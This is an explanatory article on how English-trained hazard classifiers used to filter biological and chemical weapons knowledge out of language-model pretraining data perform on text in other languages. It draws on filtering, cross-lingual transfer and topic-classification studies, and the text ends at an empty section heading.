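# How hazard classifiers trained only on English perform in other languages

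## How a classifier trained on English can work in another language

A hazard classifier is a model that scores documents for dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for building a biological or chemical weapon. Language model developers use these scores to decide which documents to leave out of the training data. Most hazard classifiers learn from English examples that people or larger models have labelled as hazardous or harmless. However, the web text they sort comes in hundreds of languages, most of which have no labelled examples. Using a classifier in a language for which it had no labelled examples is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. The language of the labelled examples is the source language, and the language in which the classifier is used is the target language.

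Filtering happens before pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers filtered data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A classifier scored the harmfulness of every document, and the researchers removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. A stricter threshold makes the model safer but less useful, because it also removes more ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant drop on tests of ordinary ability.

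The alternative, called unlearning, is to train on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards. Unlearning works poorly against an attacker who has the model's weights and can train it further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical ability took 1.5 times as much medical text after document filtering as after a leading unlearning method, and 13 times as much after a finer filter that removes individual words and word pieces from documents.

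Further training can also undo the effects of filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a billion-parameter model on the rest. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one. It needed about 2.1 million when they had also trained it against some of the removed documents during pretraining. Both experiments used English web pages, so neither tests how a filter performs on text in another language.

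### From a document to a score

Many of these classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a head. A tokenizer first cuts the document into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The encoder is a neural network already trained on a great deal of unlabelled text. It represents each token based on the words on both sides of it, and outputs a vector for the whole document. This vector is a list of several hundred numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classification head is a small layer that learns from the labelled examples to turn the vector into a score. The classifier counts a document as hazardous if its score exceeds the threshold.

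In its simplest form the head multiplies each number in the vector h by a learned weight and adds up the results with a constant:

z = w · h + b

It then converts z to a score s between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 gives 0.5. A threshold on s is equivalent to a threshold on z, and z is easier to use in worked examples.

The classifier's head can be much smaller than its encoder. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for text quality, which has the same design as a hazard classifier and differs only in its labels. Its head has one hidden layer of 256 units between a vector of 768 numbers and the sigmoid, for a total of roughly 197,000 trainable weights, while the encoder has some 270 million.

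### Why English labels can carry over

The classifier head computes a score only from a text's embedding. If a Swahili description of a laboratory procedure has the same embedding as an English description of it, the two get the same score, even though every labeled training example was in English.

Multilingual pretraining tends to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, even when they are in different languages. During pretraining, the training program hides some of the tokens in a passage and adjusts the encoder to predict them from the rest, using one shared set of weights for many languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used only separate text in each language, with no translated sentence pairs. Words with similar roles still end up close together. Turki and colleagues give the example of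 the English "Science" and the German "Wissenschaft", which are near each other because each relates in a similar way to words for concepts like "logic" and "fact".

With a simple linear head, one can write down what happens when the match is imperfect. Call the vector of an English text h and the vector of its translation h′. The score of the translation then differs from the score of the original by

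z′ − z = w · (h′ − h)

Only the part of the displacement along w, the direction the head uses to separate hazardous from harmless text, affects the score. Two translations can be far apart in the space and still get the same score if they differ only in directions perpendicular to w. But a small displacement along w toward the harmless side can move a hazardous text across the threshold.

Classification tests give an indirect measure of how well this works. XNLI tests, in 15 languages, whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Conneau and colleagues trained the larger version of their encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, on only the English examples. It scored 89.1% in English, 84.1% in French, 80.2% in Chinese, 76.9% in Hindi, 73.9% in Swahili and 73.8% in Urdu, where guessing gives about 33%. Much of the English performance carried over, but the Urdu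 score was still about 15 points lower.

A hazard filter would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The team chose the final version of the model using labelled examples from all 15 languages, which they concede is not fully zero-shot. XNLI also has three classes of equal size, whereas a hazard filter has to find a few documents among a very large number.

The English labels were the same for every target language, so the unevenness must come largely from the encoder. A comparison with multilingual BERT, an earlier encoder that Google trained only on Wikipedia, supports this. The smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, which is about the same size as multilingual BERT, beat it by under 4 points in English (85.8% against 82.1%) and by 16 points in Swahili (66.5% against 50.4%). Better pretraining helped most in the languages where multilingual BERT had the least text to learn from.

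### XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT

XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) has been the standard multilingual encoder since Facebook's AI laboratory released it in 2019. It was pretrained on about 2.5 terabytes of text in 100 languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It comes in two sizes, which produce vectors of 768 and 1,024 numbers.

The amount of text XLM-R was trained on varies widely across its 100 languages. English contributed 55.6 billion tokens, Oromo 8 million and Assamese 5 million. Conneau and colleagues estimate that an encoder of this kind usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text in a language, and Oromo and Assamese had about 100 megabytes each. A classifier built on XLM-R will return a score for an Assamese document, but there is little reason to trust that score as much as one for a French document.

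Adding languages can also lower accuracy when the encoder stays the same size. In the team's experiments, going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for the languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, and by 100 languages the XNLI average had dropped from 71.8% to 67.7%. The team called this the curse of multilinguality and found that a larger model reduces it.

The newer option is mmBERT, which Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University trained on 3 trillion tokens. It covers 1,833 languages, or 1,895 combinations of language and script. XLM-R can process at most 512 tokens at a time, which is roughly a page of English and less in languages whose words split into more tokens. mmBERT can process 8,192, which matters for scientific papers because the hazardous passage may come long after the first page.

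Marone and colleagues pretrained their model on 60 languages, then 110, and added the remaining 1,700 or so only for the last 100 billion tokens, so that the rarest languages could build on related ones the model had already learned. Their example is Faroese, which the model can learn quickly once it knows Icelandic. They tested this idea on question answering, with training examples in English. Adding the last group of languages raised the score by 15.4 points (26%) in Faroese and by 12.1 points (68%) in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Those percentages imply final scores of about 75 out of 100 for Faroese but only about 30 for Tigrinya, so a language can be among the 1,833 used in pretraining and still score poorly.

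In the same team's tests on XNLI, mmBERT averages 77.1%, a small gain over 74.6% for the smaller XLM-R. mmBERT still scores lower in Hindi (71.1%) than in English (85.9%). *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) tested quality classifiers built on both encoders and found only modest differences between the language models then trained. The comparison covered English and the 20 languages with the most web text, where the choice of encoder probably matters least.

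Marone and colleagues also point out that many languages still have little or no data, especially high-quality educational data. This probably affects hazard filtering more than most tasks, because hazard classifiers look for technical texts. An encoder that learned Tigrinya from a small number of ordinary web pages may have been trained on hardly any Tigrinya text about virology.

### Freezing the encoder or training all of it

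A developer can freeze the encoder and train only the head on the English labels. The other option is full fine-tuning, which also adjusts every weight in the encoder.

Freezing the encoder takes less compute, because the developer runs it over the corpus once, stores the vectors and can then train any number of heads on them. Sabolčec and colleagues froze theirs for this reason. Rathi and Radford did so because their labels were noisy, and they expected a simple probe on frozen vectors to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

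That second reason matters more across languages. An all-English training set is full of patterns that hold only in English, such as particular technical terms or the phrasing of abstracts. Full fine-tuning can exploit these patterns, and nothing in the English labels keeps the other languages aligned as the encoder's weights change. This argument rests on how training works, however, and the evidence contradicts its strongest version, because Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on English for the XNLI results above and the classifier still transferred.

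Freezing the encoder limits the head to the distinctions learned in pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose English encoder, to pick out medical tokens. It reached 0.794 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines hits and false alarms. Encoders that they trained themselves, with half of the text drawn from medical papers, reached 0.856. General multilingual encoders have had no such specialised pretraining in any language, so a frozen one may not separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology very well. For the biothreat filter in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead fully fine-tuned an English encoder.

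### Recall and the other measures

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. If it flags 900 of 1,000 hazardous documents, recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous.

Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common hazardous documents are. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous, recall is 97.7% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. In a million documents, the classifier catches 977 of the 1,000 hazardous ones but also flags about 23,000 harmless ones, so precision is only about 4%. Even so, removing every flagged document takes out just over 2% of the corpus, which most would consider acceptable.

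Recall matters most to a hazard filter, mainly because a miss does more harm than a false positive. A false positive removes one harmless document out of many similar ones, while a miss leaves dangerous knowledge in the corpus, and a language model can learn a surprising amount from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that contained occasional French phrases. Users could still get basic French out of it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose to filter too much in order to keep misses rare.

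Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages a model's chemistry and biology. But Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if its threshold is lowered and there is enough spare computing power for pretraining. Their result concerns a classifier with noisy English labels. Whether it extends to a classifier that performs poorly because the language has changed depends on how its scores are wrong.

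AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hazardous text higher than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance. Because AUROC only compares texts with one another, it does not depend on where the threshold is set.

### Two failures with the same recall

An invented example shows why recall and AUROC are both necessary. Suppose that in English the scores z of hazardous and harmless documents follow normal distributions (bell curves) with means of 2 and −2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, recall is 97.7% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%.

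The developer now applies the same classifier and threshold to two other languages. In language A, every score is 1.5 lower than in English, so the means are 0.5 for hazardous documents and −3.5 for harmless ones. In language B, scores for hazardous documents are also 1.5 lower, but scores for harmless documents are 1.5 higher, so the means are 0.5 and −0.5.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
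|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, hazardous documents | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean score, harmless documents | −2 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Recall at threshold 0 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| False-positive rate at threshold 0 | 2.3% | 0.02% | 30.9% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Threshold that gives 97.7% recall | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| False-positive rate at that threshold | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

Recall has fallen to 69.1% in both languages, so a test on hazardous documents alone could not tell them apart, but their AUROC values differ. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In language A, d is still 4, so the ranking is intact and the only change is a score shift. Moving the threshold to −1.5 restores the English performance exactly. In language B, d has shrunk to 1. Moving the threshold to −1.5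 brings recall back to 97.7%, but the filter then removes 84% of all harmless text in the language. The classifier has lost much of the separation between hazardous and harmless documents, which changing the threshold cannot restore.

The earlier formula for the displacement of a translated text covers both cases. The scores shift together when w · (h′ − h) is about the same for every text in the language, for instance because the encoder places all of that language's documents slightly to one side. Separation disappears when the displacement varies with the content and moves hazardous and harmless documents closer together along w. Real languages can show some of both effects. Turki and colleagues found something close to language A when they applied a quality classifier trained on Nordic languages to French. The scores were generally low, but good and bad text remained clearly apart.

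Flagging a fixed share of the highest-scoring documents in each language, instead of every document above a fixed score, needs no labels in the target language, but it can raise or lower recall. Sabolčec and colleagues use a similar method when they keep the best tenth of each language's documents by quality score. Suppose the developer flags 2.3% of documents, the share of harmless text that the filter flags in English, and hazardous documents are too rare to affect the count. In language A the threshold then moves to −1.5 and recall returns to 97.7%. In language B it moves to 1.5, because harmless text scores higher there than in English, and recall drops from 69.1% to about 16%. Without labels, the developer has no direct way of knowing whether a language is like A or B.

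A modest number of labelled documents in the target language, both hazardous and harmless, would be enough to measure how well the classifier works in that language. With 100 hazardous documents, an estimate of recall near 97.7% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to set a threshold and far more than enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.998 from one of 0.76.

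## An English biothreat filter and what it would do with text in other languages

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published one of the few detailed public accounts of a hazard filter. Several large developers had already mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but according to the team, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked. The team built and tested its own filter on English, so the results don't directly show how it would perform in other languages. But the paper describes the design in enough detail to work out where it would probably fail.

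### A keyword list followed by a classifier

The filter targets what the team calls biothreat proxy knowledge, which is biology that overlaps with what someone would need to build a biological weapon but that researchers can study without serious risk. The team's examples of it come from WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge that includes document collections. The biology collections hold 24,453 papers on proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

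To make the keyword list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extract technical terms from the proxy papers. They report 24,453 papers in the main text and 15,231, the training portion, in an appendix. In a second pass, Llama kept only the terms relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers. That left 6,178 terms.

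A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to the classifier, which the team fine-tuned from ModernBERT-large on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them proxy text.

Most of the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers. The team worried that the classifier would do badly on other kinds of text, so they had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had the 70B model label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks. It flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a low threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

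### What the filter removed

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, an English web corpus. A final phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens, half from DCLM and half from sources such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following exercises. The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document with two or more listed terms. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses both the list and the classifier in annealing.

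| | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Biothreat proxy questions, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy questions, answers scored one by one | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both kinds of proxy question. The multiple-choice set excludes questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other test, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, so it cannot use elimination, and the filtered models score close to chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of proxy papers, over ten times what the best methods applied after training could resist.

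Both variants used only the keyword list to select the 500 billion tokens of pretraining text. A model trained with the classifier in both phases scored about the same on the proxy questions (35.3% and 25.7%). The good results in English therefore came in large part from a list of English words.

### English at every stage

The corpus, the encoder and the labels are all English. O'Brien and colleagues do not discuss other languages among their limitations, although elsewhere they say that web text is hard to clean partly because it is multilingual. When they tried to make the classifier's training data more diverse, they varied the type of document but not the language.

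The team's only remark on the subject is in an appendix and concerns false positives. The annealing data included many translation exercises, and the weak filter removed some harmless ones, including a set of English sentences with French translations that mentioned drought monitoring. The team suggests that translation exercises may have caused such errors because the classifier was "only trained on English text". These few examples are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that unfamiliar text can score above a threshold as low as 0.0105.

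Flagging a document whenever any of its chunks is flagged would also produce more false positives in many other languages. An English tokenizer cuts text in these languages into more pieces, so a paper that fits into one chunk in English might need four. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks, and the errors are independent, it flags 2% of harmless one-chunk documents but 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of harmless four-chunk documents. The same rule gives the classifier more chances to catch a hazardous paper. It is unknown whether it would catch many, because an encoder trained for English can extract much less information from Thai or Amharic text than the multilingual encoders can.

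### How the keyword list limits recall

The classifier can only flag documents that reach it, so the keyword list works as a gate. The recall of the whole filter is a product:

recall = (share of hazardous documents that pass the gate) × (share of those that the classifier flags)

The gate loses little in English, where it passed 98.02% of the held-out WMDP documents on proxy topics. In other languages it would pass only documents containing English terms or terms with the same spelling. Languages written in the Latin alphabet share some technical vocabulary with English. In Arabic or Thai, a search for strings of Latin letters matches only terms the author left in English, as scientists often do. A research paper with an English abstract would probably pass, while a textbook chapter or forum post on the same subject might not.

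Nobody has published the share that passes in any other language, so the figures below are invented.

| | Hazardous documents that pass the gate | Share of those that the classifier flags | Recall of the whole filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English keyword gate, multilingual classifier | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Same gate, perfect classifier | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Gate that asks for one term instead of two | 56% | 90% | 50% |
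| No gate | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Replacing the English classifier with an excellent multilingual one barely improves recall while the gate stays in place, because even a perfect classifier reaches only 20%.

The 56% in the third row assumes that listed terms occur at random in hazardous documents, averaging 0.82 per document. On that assumption, 20% of the documents would contain at least two terms and 56% at least one. In reality, a document with one listed term is likely to contain others, so requiring only one term would help less than this. The 90% in the last row is also optimistic, because documents that pass the gate contain English terms and are therefore the easiest for the classifier. Its recall on the rest would probably be lower.

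This can make tests of such a filter misleading. If a developer measures a new multilingual classifier only on documents that passed the gate, the result is 90%, but the test leaves out the 80% of hazardous documents that never reached the classifier.

A mild version of this problem exists in the English evaluation. When the team added web documents labelled by Llama to the test set, the gate's recall rose slightly, from 98.02% to 98.21%. But the team had drawn those documents from the ones the gate had already passed, so the gate could not miss any of them, and adding 1,027 certain hits to the 9,782 WMDP documents produces exactly this rise. The team also did not measure the filter's accuracy on the pretraining data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. So even in English, nobody knows what share of the hazardous documents on ordinary web pages the gate passes to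 the classifier.

### Removing or repairing the gate

The gate is meant to save compute, but the saving is small relative to training. Running the classifier on the 8.42% of pretraining documents that passed the gate took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. Running it on all 410 million documents would take about 12 times as much, or 2.6%. The true figure is probably lower, because longer documents take more compute to classify and are more likely to pass the gate by containing two listed terms. The simplest fix for a multilingual corpus is therefore to drop the gate and run a multilingual classifier on every document.

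Another option is to have a language model translate the list's 6,178 terms. This could be done cheaply, but the 40% rule depends on counts from English papers, and a term that is rare outside virology in English may have an everyday meaning in another language. Checking this requires a collection of proxy and general biology papers in each language, and the problem arose because similar labelled data was missing.

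Without labels, a developer can still measure the share of documents that pass the gate in each language. That share was 8.42% for English web pages. If only a tiny share of Korean web pages passed, the most likely explanation would be that the gate was not working in Korean, although differences in what people write about would also contribute.

A filter's weakness in smaller languages can matter even if most of the corpus is English. Suppose that 10% of the hazardous documents are in other languages, and that the filter catches 98% of the English ones and 18% of the others. It then misses 2% of the English documents and 82% of the others, which together make up 10% of all hazardous documents. That is five times the share it would miss in an all-English corpus.

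An experiment by Rathi and Radford suggests that an increase like this would matter. They simulated a worse classifier by randomly swapping its labels between medical and non-medical, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. When errors were rare, even a small increase made the filter much less effective, but further errors made less difference once they were common. However, random swaps scatter errors across the whole corpus, while a language gap leaves complete documents in place. Complete documents are probably easier to learn from, but a model trained on a fact only in Turkish may be less able to use it in English.

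### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold is the easiest way to raise a classifier's recall, and the biothreat filter's threshold is already very low, at a z-score of about −4.5. A document with a z-score of 0 in English could lose about 4.5 points in another language and the classifier would still flag it. The low threshold doesn't help with documents that the gate never passed to the classifier, because they have no score.

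In an experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational web pages, Rathi and Radford found that a low threshold can make up for a poor classifier. They filtered the pages with a classifier trained on 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them from academic sources such as PubMed and arXiv. They varied the share of tokens removed and trained models of different sizes on what remained. At large enough scale, the models trained on the most heavily filtered text came closest to being poor at medicine and good at everything else. However, heavier filtering also made the models worse on non-medical text.

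Their explanation is that a classifier with a low threshold removes nearly all the hazardous text and most, but not all, of the harmless text. A large enough model can then learn what it needs from the remaining harmless text. In principle this applies to any classifier that does better than chance. But the experiment used their best classifier, so it did not directly test whether this holds for bad ones.

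In Language B from the earlier invented example, the scores of hazardous and harmless text have moved close together. Lowering the threshold to restore recall there leaves 2.3% of the hazardous text and 16% of the harmless text, so hazardous documents are about seven times rarer in the remaining text than before. The filter works by that measure, but the developer has also lost 84% of the harmless text in that language. English has enough text to absorb such a loss, but a low-resource language has little to begin with.

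Developers who have no labels in the target language could have a weak classifier label documents in that language, then train a stronger classifier on those labels. Rathi and Radford also tested this method in English, using a 13-million-parameter model to label data for a 224-million-parameter one. The stronger classifier did better than the weaker one when the labels applied to single tokens, but consistently did worse when they applied to whole documents, as they do in most hazard filters.

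### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples and ran it over the entire corpus without first filtering by keyword. Every document therefore has a score, so if the model scores a Hindi document badly, the developer can look at the score and perhaps correct for it. Chen and colleagues do not say which languages the corpus or the labelled examples covered, so the model's recall outside English is unknown.

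They also tried a list of hazardous names in parallel with the classifier, so that either could flag a document. In English this gave no consistent improvement. In a multilingual corpus, this setup has an advantage over using the list as a gate, because an English list used in parallel can raise recall but not lower it.

The most useful lesson for other languages is that a filter can score well on synthetic documents and still fail on real ones. The team had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless and harmful ones by answering questions from two benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given instructions but no extra training, did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. The team then filtered real pretraining data with both, using Claude to check what the small model had flagged. The resulting language model did slightly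 better on weapons-related questions, rather than worse, than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Anyone who tests a filter in Swahili on machine-written or machine-translated documents runs the same risk.

### Direct evidence from other languages

A search of research preprints found no test of a CBRN pretraining filter in any language other than English. The search would miss tests that developers ran privately or reported only in the documents they publish with their models.

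There is some evidence that training data in other languages contains hazardous text that an English filter could miss. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), researchers built a full-text search for language model training data and looked up the names of chemicals. Common industrial chemicals had very high counts, mostly for innocent reasons, but rare terms with an unmistakable link to chemical weapons also appeared in substantial numbers outside English. These counts do not show how many of the documents contain usable instructions.

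Existing tests for CBRN risks mostly measure finished models, and they too are mostly in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes evaluations and public benchmarks for these risks as "especially concentrated in English". Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages and tend to deal with toxicity, hate speech and child safety.

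The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons, which also apply to filters. Hazardous material in other languages is often hard to obtain or has no expert labels. Labelling it takes people who are both fluent in the language and trained in a field such as virology. Every translator or translation service that handles the material adds a risk of leaks.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided some of this by using a language model to label their web documents, but this method becomes less reliable outside English. The Forum describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judgments differed noticeably from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so abundant data does not guarantee good labels.

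Filters for more ordinary harms already cover other languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual language model and a filter that removed toxic text in nine languages, with a separate classification head for each language on top of XLM-R vectors. This approach needs labelled examples in every language, which would be expensive to create for hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and questions, all in English.

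The WMDP papers are available to researchers on request, and O'Brien's team set aside 2,444 of the proxy papers for testing. As an inexpensive first test of the keyword gate, a developer could machine-translate a hundred of these into each language and count how many still contain at least two of the listed terms. The count would probably be too high, because translation software tends to leave technical terms in English where a native author might use a local word.

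## Topic classification in 200 languages and in disease reports

Until someone runs a test like that on hazardous documents, the largest body of related evidence comes from topic classification. A hazard filter mostly has to judge what a document is about, and a classifier that cannot tell health from politics will not recognize virology in a language such as Yoruba. In *SIB-200*, Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested topic classification in 205 languages and dialects, far more than any hazard study covers.

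### One set of labels for 205 languages

The test sentences come from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. The English originals come from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (travel guides). Four native English speakers on the team labelled 2,009 of them by topic, and each label also applies to every translation of that sentence.

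The annotators often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They split evenly, for example, over whether a sentence about the heart pumping blood was science or health. The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts. The team then dropped the sentences that fitted no topic, along with most of the smaller topics. That left 1,004 sentences on science and technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography.

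Each language has 701 sentences for training, 99 for tuning and 204 for testing. Since the content and labels are the same in every language, differences between languages come from the language, the translation or the model. Science and technology makes up a quarter of the test set, so a classifier that always picks it scores 25%. With 204 test sentences, the standard error is about 2 points for a score near 90% and 3.5 points near 50%, so a small gap between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference.

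Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the larger XLM-R on the 701 training sentences in the target language. Separately, they fine-tuned it on the English sentences only and applied it to every other language. They compared both with GPT-4, which they gave an English prompt listing the topics, with no examples. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest language families and a few others.

| | Languages | XLM-R, trained in the target language | XLM-R, trained in English | GPT-4, prompted |
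|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 76.6 |
| Dravidian (such as Tamil) | 4 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 69.6 |
| Indo-European | 79 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.6 |
| Turkic | 11 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 59.2 |
| Afro-Asiatic (such as Arabic) | 21 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 54.6 |
| Austronesian (such as Malay) | 21 | 73.9 | 64.0 | 47.1 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 9 | 65.4 | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Atlantic-Congo (such as Yoruba) | 34 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 29.2 |
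| Nilotic (such as Luo) | 5 | 53.7 | 34.8 | 10.1 |
| All languages | 205 | 76.1 | 68.8 | 52.6 |

On average, classifiers trained in English scored about 7 points lower than those trained in the target language. Most of that loss was in language families that already scored poorly. English labels worked as well as local ones in Dravidian languages, but they lowered already poor scores by 16 points in Atlantic-Congo languages. Training on French, Arabic or Chinese gave averages within half a point of the English one, which again suggests that the loss comes from the encoder, not the English labels.

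The English-trained scores average about 84% for Europe, 79% for western and central Asia, 77% for southern Asia, 72% for eastern and south-eastern Asia, 55% for the Americas, 46% for Africa and 44% for Oceania. The averages for the Americas and Oceania cover only five and four languages, respectively. Region predicts the scores only roughly. Within Africa, Afrikaans scored 88.7%, Egyptian Arabic 86.2% and Amharic 84.1%, while Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Yoruba all scored about 34%. XLM-R's pretraining data included only two of the 34 Atlantic-Congo languages, which accounts for much of Africa's low average.

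### Script and pretraining text

Among languages in XLM-R's pretraining data, those written in the Latin alphabet average about 86% (excluding English) and those in other scripts about 87%, so using a non-Latin script doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Languages missing from the pretraining data average about 54%.

| | Script | In XLM-R's pretraining data | Trained in English | Trained in the target language |
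|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | Arabic | yes | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Georgian | Georgian | yes | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Khmer | Khmer | yes | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | yes | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Oromo | Latin | yes, very little | 45.8 | 62.0 |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | no | 49.1 | 67.7 |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | no | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| Yoruba | Latin | no | 33.6 | 49.6 |
| Maori | Latin | no | 32.4 | 53.9 |
| Tibetan | Tibetan | no | 23.0 | 25.0 |

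Amharic and Tigrinya are related and share a script, yet their scores differ by 35 points. Scores in Georgian, which has its own alphabet, were nearly as high as in Persian. Yoruba and Maori share most of their letters with English, but this did little to raise their scores.

Script does matter in two situations. One is when a language appears in a different script from the one the encoder learned. Tajik is closely related to Persian but is written in Cyrillic, and it scored 53 points lower. Modern Standard Arabic scored 88.1% in Arabic letters and 39.3% for the same words in Latin letters. This could matter for web text, because people often type Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters in forums and chats.

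XLM-R also fails when its tokenizer has no entries for a language's script. Tibetan, Santali, N'Ko and Tamazight all scored between 23% and 26%, which is what always guessing the same topic would give. Training on 701 sentences in the language did not help, because the tokenizer turns nearly all of the characters into the same "unknown" token, so the encoder receives almost no information. A hazard classifier built on XLM-R would give almost every Tibetan document a similar score, so any threshold would keep nearly all Tibetan text or remove nearly all of it. A small network that takes only the n-grams (short text sequences) in each sentence as input reached 72.1% in Tibetan after training on the same 701 sentences.

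That simple classifier also beat XLM-R in many African languages that use the Latin alphabet. In Yoruba it scored 62.6%, against 49.6% for XLM-R trained on the same Yoruba data and 33.6% for XLM-R trained on English data. When the encoder hardly covers a language, a basic method trained on several hundred labeled examples in that language can therefore perform far better than transfer from English.

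Some pretraining text seems to be enough in most cases. Adelani and colleagues found that XLM-R, when trained in the target language, exceeded 80% in almost every language with at least 0.1 gigabytes of pretraining text, and that gains levelled off above 1 gigabyte. Assamese and Oromo both had about 0.1 gigabytes, but when the training sentences were English, Assamese scored 86.1% and Oromo 45.8%. Assamese is closely related to Bengali and shares most of its letters, and XLM-R was pretrained on plenty of Bengali text, whereas Oromo has no such relative. An encoder can therefore do much better in a small language than the amount of text suggests if a larger related language uses the same script. Maithili and Magahi, which are related to Hindi and share its script, scored about 86% although neither was in the pretraining data.

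Glot-500, an encoder that covers 500 languages, scored lower than XLM-R in almost every language, even with training in the target language. Adelani and colleagues suggest that this is because much of Glot-500's pretraining text was religious, while the test sentences are closer to news.

Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, repeated the test with each of 194 languages as the source and each as the target, using a small classifier on frozen vectors from multilingual BERT. Accuracy averaged 68.3% when BERT's pretraining data included both languages, 46.5% when it included only the target, 36.1% when it included only the source and 33.2% when it included neither. English is always in the pretraining data, so a developer with English labels can expect roughly 68.3% if the target language is also in that data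 and 36.1% if it is not.

The same team converted all the text to Latin letters to remove differences in script. For a classifier that used counts of short character sequences and no pretrained encoder, this raised average transfer accuracy only from 20.1% to 22.5%. A shared alphabet helps little when training has not linked the words of the two languages.

### Newer encoders and language models

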